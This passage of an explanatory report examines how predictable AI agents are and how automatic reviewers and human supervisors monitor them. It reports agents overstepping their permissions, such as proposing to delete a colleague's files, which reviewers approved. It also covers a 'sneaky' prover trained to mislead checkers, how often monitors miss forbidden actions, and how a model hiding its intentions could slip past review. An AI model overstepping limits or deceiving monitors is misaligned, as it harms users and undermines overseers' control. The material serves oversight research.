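Abichandani and colleagues also directly compared the actions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model across runs. On ToolSandbox, training with the consistency reward cut disagreement between runs by about half, from 0.67 to 0.32. On τ²-bench, whose airline tasks are the most like handling refunds, it made almost no difference (0.87 before and 0.88 after). Training the model on examples of expert work helped more there, reducing disagreement to 0.80 and raising the share of runs that fully succeeded from 11% to 25%, compared with 12.5% for the consistency reward.

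That model's variation score on τ²-bench got worse partly because of one task. Its average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125, and the standard deviation fell from 0.52 to 0.35 because the agent failed more often.

A model can also complete more of a task without finishing it more often. On ToolSandbox, the same model fully succeeded on 25% of runs after training, compared with 30% before. The difference is three runs out of 64, so it could easily be chance.

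Nobody supervised these agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training saves human attention. The training could make supervision harder if it removes the disagreements that expose errors, which Mehta and Datta's instruction to commit to a strategy might also do. The prediction network may be more useful to a supervisor than the reward. It estimates at each turn how much an agent's runs would diverge, without rerunning the agent, so a supervisor could use it to choose which conversations to read. The researchers didn't test this use.

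### Rules and judgement

A company that trains a model also has to decide how much the model should follow fixed rules and how much it should use its own judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that rules make behaviour more transparent and predictable in advance, and make violations easier to identify. It adds that rules don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them and that they make a model harder to manipulate.

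How easily violations can be identified matters most for monitoring. If the refund agent may pay only the original card, software can check every refund without a person. If it may choose the payment method that seems best for the customer, someone has to read the conversation to know whether it chose well.

Anthropic nevertheless relies mainly on Claude's judgement, keeping firm rules for a few high-stakes cases and explaining its reasons in the others. It attributes most foreseeable harmful behaviour to bad values, limited knowledge, or too little wisdom to turn good values into good actions. It therefore wants Claude to have the values, knowledge and wisdom to act well even in situations that rule-writers did not foresee, where rules work less well. If a customer's original card account has closed, for example, an agent that understands why the shop restricts refunds could ask for proof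 of identity and refer the case to the manager instead of sending the refund to the closed account.

Explaining the reasons can also help people predict what a model will do in a new situation, provided that it reasons as its developer intended. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that many parts of the constitution offer broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. But it also contains definitions, examples, ranked priorities and hard constraints, which Shany regards as concrete guidance for shaping and interpreting Claude's decisions.

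Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts more emphasis on firm limits. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that models would have to accept correction and shutdown, communicate in ways people can understand, and treat any breach of the code as a failure. An agent that can't finish a task within the code should therefore leave it unfinished. The code is meant to stop AI systems from going to dangerous lengths to complete a task.

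Microsoft's overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control of AI, and it cites recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as a reason for urgency, according to *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026). *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had already accepted that keeping this control could make its AI less capable. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* favours systems that work within limits, often in one field, over highly autonomous ones.

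An agent that stops instead of breaking a rule could save its supervisor a lot of searching. Suppose five in every hundred refunds can't be completed within a shop's policy. If the agent finds a way around the policy, those five look normal, and the manager has to review about 90 of the hundred refunds to catch 90% of them, which takes 540 minutes at six minutes each. If the agent stops, the manager doesn't have to look for the five unfinished refunds, and dealing with them takes 50 minutes at ten minutes each.

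This works only for violations that the agent recognises. If it misreads a message and refunds the wrong item, it has no reason to stop, and the manager still has to find the error. Microsoft hasn't yet trained any models on the draft, so there are no results on how often its models would stop when they should, or how often they would abandon tasks they could have finished properly. It plans to use a revised version from 2027.

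## Whether more capable agents are harder to predict

The last of the five premises is that the attention a predictable agent saves is worth more than any capability lost. If the most capable agents were also the most predictable, no capability would be lost. One reason to think they can't be comes from chess, where nobody can foresee every move of a better player.

### The chess argument

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about an intelligence greater than our own. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began by saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write such a story.

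The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this problem into an argument. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves, and programmers who build a better player than themselves give up the ability to predict all of its moves.

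By the same reasoning, a supervisor who could foresee every step of an agent's solution to a hard programming problem could have solved the problem alone. But people often delegate work they could do themselves, to save time. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes an exception for domains so simple and closed that people may already know the best play. Noughts and crosses is one such domain, and processing an ordinary refund comes close. The manager knows every step the refund agent should take, and a better agent would follow those steps more reliably.

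The principle also applies only to predictions made without a machine's help. A reader objects in a comment on the Arbital page that someone could in theory work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, although this would take far too long. A shop can similarly run a copy of its agent on a copy of its database before letting the real one act. This test run predicts the real run only if the agent behaves the same way both times. A consistent agent can therefore be much more skilled than its supervisor and still be easy to predict.

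### Predicting the result instead of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves, but they could predict that it would try to win. As a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure of the result. Arbital calls this combination Vingean uncertainty.

Two agents can be equally hard to predict but differ in skill. Suppose you estimate the chance of each move Deep Blue might make, and another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your estimates. You are exactly as unsure of RandomBlue's next move as of Deep Blue's, but you have a much better chance of beating RandomBlue. When Deep Blue surprises you, it has probably found something you missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

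A manager who sees the refund agent do something surprising has to decide which of these explanations is more likely. Surprises can be worth checking even when most of them are improvements. Suppose a very good agent makes mistakes in ten of every 1,000 refund conversations and does something surprising in 20. If five of those 20 surprises are mistakes, a manager who could pick out the surprises would find half the mistakes by reading 2% of the conversations.

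Being sure that an agent will succeed is also useful only if the agent is trying to do what the supervisor wants. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes this as a major challenge with a misaligned superintelligence, since people could predict that it would achieve its goals but not what it would do along the way. The same problem could arise with a refund agent trained to maximise customer satisfaction. Its manager could safely predict that customers would be satisfied, but not whether each refund would follow the policy.

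### When the steps matter

A chess player's moves need no supervision because they can't do harm outside the game and the rules determine who won. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

An agent with access to a company's systems can cause harmful side effects while reaching a correct result. An agent's steps also matter when the procedure is part of the task, as with the customer's consent to a refund, or when people can't detect a mistake from the result alone, as with the single fruit fly.

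Even when an agent is hard to predict, its supervisor rarely needs to predict every step. Knowing what the agent won't do is often enough, and limits enforced by software can guarantee that. Such a limit makes the agent less capable only when breaking it would have been useful.

### Stronger chess players can be easier to predict

The chess argument shows that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one perfectly, but not that strong players are harder to predict than weak ones. Some chess data suggests that strong players are easier to predict.

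In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained a set of neural networks called Maia to predict the moves of chess players at different skill levels. Each network learned from 12 million online games. The lowest-level network, Maia 1100, learned from the games of players rated around 1100 on a site where the average rating was 1525.

The researchers then compared Maia's predictions with the moves of two chess programs, Leela and Stockfish, in positions from games between people. Maia 1100 chose the same move as the weakest version of Leela 32% of the time. As Leela got stronger, agreement rose to 39%, 48%, 54% and 57%. With Stockfish, it stayed between 38% and 43% at every strength tested.

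The habits of weak human players predicted the moves of the strongest version of the chess engine Leela much better than those of the weakest version, which had learned little more than random play. A position may have many bad moves but only one good one, which is often obvious, such as recapturing a piece. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that people's good moves were easier to predict than their bad ones.

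But a whole game can be hard to predict even when most individual moves are predictable. If a predictor has a 57% chance of getting each move right, and the moves are treated as independent, its chance of getting ten in a row is 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. Similarly, a supervisor may find each of an agent's steps unsurprising and still be unable to predict the outcome of a long run.

### Choosing a plan that people expect

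Robotics researchers have studied what a machine gives up by behaving as people expect. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, call a plan explicable if it is close to the plan an observer would expect. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book by Subbarao Kambhampati and others, describes the planner as minimising a weighted sum:

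cost of the plan + *w* × distance from the expected plan

If the weight *w* is zero, the robot picks the most efficient plan, and a larger *w* makes it accept a less efficient one to behave as expected. The chosen plan must still work, but *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) notes that it may no longer be the best one for the robot.

Kulkarni and colleagues combine three measures of distance. The simplest is the share of actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If the refund agent takes the four expected steps and also opens the returns policy, the plans share four of five distinct actions, so the distance is 0.2. This measure ignores order, as does Rabanser and colleagues' action-mix score. The other two compare how one action makes the next possible and how the situation changes after each step.

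The researchers first tested the method on a simulated self-driving car. Ten people marked each of the car's actions as expected or not. In all 13 test problems, they expected more of the actions in the explicable plan than in the most efficient one. The explicable plan was less efficient in seven problems and equally efficient in the other six. For example, a car can signal before changing lanes instead of afterwards without losing efficiency.

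In another test, a robot delivered drinks and electronic devices. The plan that scored best put both on one tray, while people expected separate trips, which took longer. The single trip scored best only because the scoring left out the risk of a spill. If there were a 2% chance of ruining a $500 device, that trip would carry an expected loss of $10. People's expectations can reflect side effects that an agent's designers overlooked.

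These experiments measured whether behaviour seemed expected, but not how long people spent monitoring it. Kulkarni and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations, so a familiar plan may still be unsafe.

### What an unusual plan has to be worth

For a supervisor, the cost of an unusual plan is mainly the extra time it takes to review. Suppose an agent can do a task in either of two ways, and a minute of the supervisor's time costs $1:

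| | Unusual plan | Familiar plan |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the agent | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| Review time | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total cost | $7.00 | $2.40 |

The familiar plan is cheaper overall, although it costs 40% more to run. The unusual plan is better only if its result is worth over $4.60 more. This assumes the supervisor catches the same share of errors in both.

The familiar plan costs 40 cents more to run than the unusual one but saves five minutes per review, so it pays for itself only if the supervisor reviews at least 8% of tasks.

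A supervisor can also become familiar with an unusual plan. If the supervisor needed six minutes for each of the first ten reviews and one minute for each review after that, the first ten tasks would cost $46 more than with the familiar plan. Each later task would cost 40 cents less, so the supervisor would recover the $46 after another 115 tasks. If the agent invented a different plan every time, the supervisor would never recover the extra cost.

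Sometimes an unusual plan produces a much better result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a test on τ²-bench in which a distressed airline customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The policy doesn't allow flight changes on those tickets, so the expected response was a refusal. The agent noticed that the policy allows a customer to upgrade the cabin and then change the flights. The benchmark marked this solution as a failure because its designers hadn't anticipated it.

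If keeping the customer is worth more than the extra review, the airline should welcome this plan. The example also shows that a supervisor can check a plan they couldn't have thought of, since confirming that both steps are allowed takes only a few lines of the policy. But Anthropic adds that in other contexts a clever workaround could count as cheating, so the supervisor has to work out whether the airline meant to allow this one. The steps matter too, because if the flight change failed after the upgrade, the customer would have paid for a cabin they didn't need.

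### Random errors in larger models

The cost of monitoring also depends on whether an agent's remaining errors follow a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is random, using the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays constant between attempts, and variance reflects the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model repeats all its mistakes and 1 if the mistakes are entirely random.

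The erratic and steady refund agents from earlier both fail 10% of the time. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the erratic agent averages 0.9 on every refund. Its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so 90% of its error is random, compared with none of the steady agent's.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The random share of errors grew with the length of the run. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors were more random in the longer attempts, although accuracy was about the same.

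*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long runs may produce more varied mistakes because of the questions rather than the models. A short argument might justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could justify several. The cause makes little difference to a supervisor, who can expect more varied mistakes either way.

The effect of model size was less clear. On easy questions, a smaller share of larger Qwen3 models' errors was random. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the rise was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models made smaller errors, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so more of the remaining error was random.

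*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. It also points out that a model with tiny errors could still score as highly incoherent. A reply on the researchers' behalf agreed that some of the wording overstated the implications and that the term "coherence" caused confusion. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, still expects measurements like these to predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments would.

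The distinction between the share and the amount of random error is important for monitoring. Suppose an old model makes ten errors in every 100 refunds. Five are random, and the other five are always on gift-card refunds, which make up a fifth of the total. A better model makes only two errors on average, but 80% of them are random. How many conversations the manager has to read depends on the goal:

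| Manager's goal | Reviews with the old model | Reviews with the better model |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% of errors | 80 | 88 |
| Miss no more than one error per 100 refunds | 80 | 38 |

The better model is slightly harder to monitor if the standard is the share of bad refunds a manager catches, and much easier if the standard is the number that get through. Most shops probably care more about the number that get through.

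Averaging several attempts reduces random error. In a test with o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias didn't change. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents because many real actions can't be undone. They tested models from summer 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

### Training for solutions that are easy to check

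Training a model to write readable output is a more direct way to measure how much performance it loses by doing so. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They found that training a model only to get the right answers made its solutions harder for people to check.

Their alternative used a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

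1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover, in a "helpful" role, earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns rewards for *incorrect* solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the new solutions.

Over the training rounds, people under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the only checker in training was a small model. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, so the training had also produced a model better at misleading them.

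The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

This is a large loss of accuracy in exchange for easier checking. On 100 problems, the checkable model would make 40 errors and the more accurate model 20. If a reviewer caught half of the more accurate model's errors, ten would get through. To let only ten through with the checkable model, the reviewer would have to catch three-quarters of its errors and correct 30 answers instead of ten.

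Kim and Lee avoided most of this loss by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to find the right answer. A translator then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Training rewards convincing versions of right answers and penalises very convincing versions of wrong ones.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver's solutions were correct 57.0% of the time and the translated ones 56.9%. A model trained with a method similar to Kirchner's got 22.3%. That model wrote its proof without working through the problem first. Kim and Lee think this may explain part of its poor result, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of dividing the work.

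The study used small, old models and didn't test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. The solutions became shorter and better structured, but a neat argument can make a wrong answer more persuasive, as the experiments on explanations showed.

The method also suits mathematics better than most agents' work. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer, so rewriting it does no harm. But a manager checking a refund needs to know what happened in the conversation. A translator could shorten the trace, but it couldn't make up for the agent failing to get the customer's consent.

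### Better models that are also more consistent

In many tests, the more accurate models are also more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent of the four models Mehta compared, and the four most accurate agents in Princeton's tracker also had the most consistent results. However, Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

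In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. They reworded each question without changing its meaning and removed random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording. Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate and more consistent.

Part of the gain in consistency is arithmetic, because the results of a model that is nearly always right can't vary much. If a model has the same chance of success on every task, raising that chance from 60% to 95% raises its outcome consistency score from 0.04 to 0.81. A supervisor benefits from steadier results whatever causes them.

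High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency. The largest Qwen3 model got 94.2% of the school mathematics questions right in their original wording, but averaged 88.9% across all the wordings. Taking its most common answer to each question raised its accuracy to 92.4%. Across all the models and tests, changing the wording produced conflicting answers to as many as 47% of questions.

There is less evidence about agents built on the newest models. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the app-building company Lovable reports that the model did 22% better than Opus 4.7 on Lovable's hardest coding tasks, with "far less variance run to run". This is weak evidence because Anthropic chose the quotation to promote the model, and the quotation lacks a figure for the variance.

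Yagubyan found that an agent's consistency depended more on how well people specified the task than on which of six models it used. A team may therefore be able to make its agent more consistent by clarifying the instructions, without giving up a more capable model.

Restricting what an agent may do is more likely to reduce its capability. A fixed workflow that rejected every change to a basic economy ticket would be easy to monitor, but it would have turned away the airline customer. A restriction can still be worthwhile. The refund workflow described earlier saved a net 395 minutes of attention per hundred refunds. At $1 a minute, an agent with more freedom would need to produce results worth an average of $3.95 more per refund to make up for the extra checking.

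## Moving human attention from every action to the exceptions

A team can also save attention without making its agent more predictable. The user, a separate program or the agent itself can pick out the few moments that need a person and let the agent work on its own the rest of the time. This approach is most developed in coding agents, so most of the evidence is about them.

### How experienced users supervise

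In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They cut the agent off in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between an instruction and its next stop.)

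Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions could also come from a larger share of automatic sessions, even if nobody got better at spotting trouble. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action, because they can say no at the prompt instead, and 21% of turns in automatic sessions, where they don't approve each action. If all sessions have the same number of turns, increasing the share of automatic sessions from 20% to 40% raises the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%.

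Automatic approval may have risen for several reasons. Users may have learned where the agent fails and stopped checking the rest. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. This fits that explanation but doesn't show that users had expected the problem.

Users may trust agents more because the models have improved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, across all users, the longest runs grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic doubts that capability was the only cause.

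Self-selection is also likely. The study covered people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged at least about five a day. People who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before then. Heavy users may also know more about their work. In its June 2026 study, Anthropic found that an instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice, and the gap appeared in every kind of work.

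Finally, users may have grown tired of approving commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. Someone who had learned where the agent tends to make mistakes would have more reason to write narrow rules than to switch off nearly all the prompts.

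The usage data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't show what share of the agents' mistakes users catch, so experienced users may be supervising more efficiently or just missing more mistakes.

### How an automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code's automatic reviewer works:

1. Ordinary software allows actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
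2. A language model checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model reasons about the action and decides again.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and the person takes over.

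The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that a persuasive excuse couldn't sway the decision. Clear explanations may make an agent easier for a person to supervise, but they make no difference to this reviewer.

The second check greatly reduces false alarms but misses more real problems. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had agreed to.

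Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. At those error rates, the reviewer would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions. If every block went to the user, five out of six interruptions would be false alarms. Sending blocked actions back to the agent first avoids most of these false alarms.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent needs no approval. Without the reviewer, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals, so the user had to deal with only three.

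If each prompt took 30 seconds, the user's time would fall from six hours to 90 seconds, a far larger saving than any experiment on predictable errors has found. But the user never sees a dangerous action that the reviewer approves. In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer caught 90.3% of the cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantees, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

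### Harm in everyday use

Automatic review handles the permission prompts, 97% of which users approve anyway. This frees people to focus on the agent's plans, which they reject far more often.

To see whether this leads to more harm, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live company database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review.

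These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode is safer overall. If the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, serious harm would affect 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all automatic ones. Automatic mode would then have the higher overall rate of serious harm, despite having the lower rate among flagged sessions.

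Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so manual sessions may have included more opportunities for serious harm. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and one model determined what counted as harm.

The comparison appeared in the same announcement as the experiment with paid testers, so Anthropic had the same commercial interest in the result. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions of Claude Code use automatic review by default on every plan. Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constant approvals, but points out that it still lets some dangerous commands through.

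Outside researchers got much worse results when users left the limits of a task unstated. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked an agent to clean up old experiment files. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well as the user's, and the reviewer approved.

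Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the task allowed. The reviewer in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35 such actions, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. All three also blocked some permitted actions, and none blocked forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

The benchmark is deliberately ambiguous, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a person with the same information would also have had to guess.

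### When the exception reaches a person

Giving people fewer decisions saves attention only if they handle the remaining ones well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

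One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions a language model picked out, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| | Approve everything | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
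| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time per unrequested action blocked | 34 seconds | 32 seconds | 46 seconds |

The automatic reviewer flagged every unrequested action and removed eight of the 11 harmless prompts. People then spent about 12 seconds on each remaining prompt instead of eight, but they still approved nearly half of the unrequested actions, no fewer than before, so the burden of monitoring hardly changed.

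People who wrote their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan couldn't establish why this group approved more.

Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Still, people in all three groups felt very much in control, including those who blocked the least.

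*The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, argues that for this kind of reason, human oversight of agents is often weaker than it looks. Passi and Singh say that a supervisor needs to know what the agent can and can't do, see clearly what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to step in before the damage is done. Companies tend to provide the control and the chance to step in, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

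A supervisor who can pause an agent but doesn't know when to do so is only nominally in charge, but may still be blamed. Passi and Singh therefore want organisations to give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent. Their evidence comes mainly from fieldwork in one biology laboratory, so it shows how oversight can fail but not how often it does.

Automatic review could make this problem worse. Unlike someone who approves every step, a person called in after two hours and 20 blocked actions hasn't seen the earlier steps, and has to work out what the agent was trying to do before judging the next one. Each interruption may therefore take longer, even though there are fewer of them.

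### Agents that ask for help

An agent can also ask for human attention itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it clarified a vague request. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can recognize its own uncertainty to some extent, but warns that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

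To decide when to ask, an agent has to estimate its chance of success. Let *p* be that chance, *L* the loss if it fails and *c* the cost of asking. If the person always gives the right answer, the agent should ask when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If a bad refund costs the shop $50 and a question takes $2 of the manager's time, the refund agent should ask whenever its chance of error is above 4%. An agent that reports 98% confidence in refunds it gets right only 90% of the time will never ask, and one that reports 90% confidence on every refund will always ask. To ask useful questions, an agent needs both calibration, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and discrimination, meaning its confidence is higher for the refunds it gets right than for those it gets wrong.

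*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) extends this rule so that an agent keeps updating its estimate as it works and hands the task to a stronger model when that is worth the cost. In simulations, the method failed when the agent's estimates were badly calibrated.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask the right questions. They took programming and database tasks and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents usually discovered the gaps only after starting work. The agents could question a simulated person, who answered only questions about the gaps.

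Four leading models solved 86–91% of the database tasks when given all the details, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for the missing ones. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, raised 61% of the missing details, and only 54% of its questions addressed a missing detail. A supervisor would have spent time on many pointless questions and still received work based on wrong guesses.

The researchers score both faults together, using the harmonic mean of the share of gaps the agent finds and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and finds four of five gaps scores only 14.5%. Developers can improve this skill directly through training. When the researchers trained a smaller model to raise this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the domain it hadn't trained on.

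An agent also has to notice the problem in time. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each pair, the agent should go ahead, and in the other, a single change means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts, or never does, gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something they couldn't undo. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel before finding that the next flight had no window seats. Liu and colleagues also found that knowing when to stop was largely independent of general skill at the tasks, so a more capable agent won't necessarily be better at asking. Both benchmarks date from the first half of 2026, and newer models may score higher.

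### Whether predictability and automatic review work together

Predictability and automatic review can partly replace each other. A manager whose software reliably catches bad refunds doesn't need to learn where the agent fails, and a manager who knows that all the errors are in gift-card refunds can do without the software.

They can also work together, because unusual behaviour stands out more when an agent is normally steady. Suppose an agent gets ten of 1,000 refunds wrong, eight of them in conversations where it takes unusual steps, and software flags every such conversation. The software flags 206 conversations if the agent is erratic and also takes unusual steps in 20% of its correct refunds, but only 28 if the agent is steady and does so in 2%. If the manager spends six minutes reviewing each flagged conversation, finding the same eight errors takes under three hours with the steady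 agent instead of almost 21.

This fails if the steady agent's mistakes look like its usual behavior. If only one of its ten bad refunds looked unusual, the manager would read 21 conversations and find one error.

Both effects appeared in the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a plot of the agent's data should show two lines rising and falling in turn. If the lines didn't alternate, the researcher could tell at a glance that something was wrong. But if the agent shifted every label by one video frame, the plot would still look right. The regularity here is in the flies rather than the agent, but the limitation is the same: errors that preserve the expected pattern are hard to notice.

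*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor tested whether their automatic reviewer blocked routine work. They drew 6,122 labelled examples from about 12 hours of their colleagues' sessions and added artificial examples of serious harm, which is rare in ordinary use. About 7% of conversations now lead to at least one interruption.

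They also had to make the reviewer more predictable. It sometimes allowed an action in six of ten attempts and blocked the same action in the other four. This usually meant its instructions were unclear, so they tightened the instructions until its decisions were more consistent.

No published experiment appears to have varied how predictable an agent is and measured how well an automatic reviewer catches its errors. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who added the missing limits to each request, such as that the agent could delete only the user's own files. The reviewers then missed 8–26% of the 132 forbidden actions that had broken rules left unstated in the original requests, down from 67–92%. The reviewers also blocked fewer permitted actions.

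The same sentence that made the reviewers more accurate also made the agents easier to predict. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. The share of Claude Code's tasks that ended correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

The researchers could write complete limits because they had the answer key. A user has to think of the limits in advance, and most people in Yan's study avoided committing to even four simple rules.
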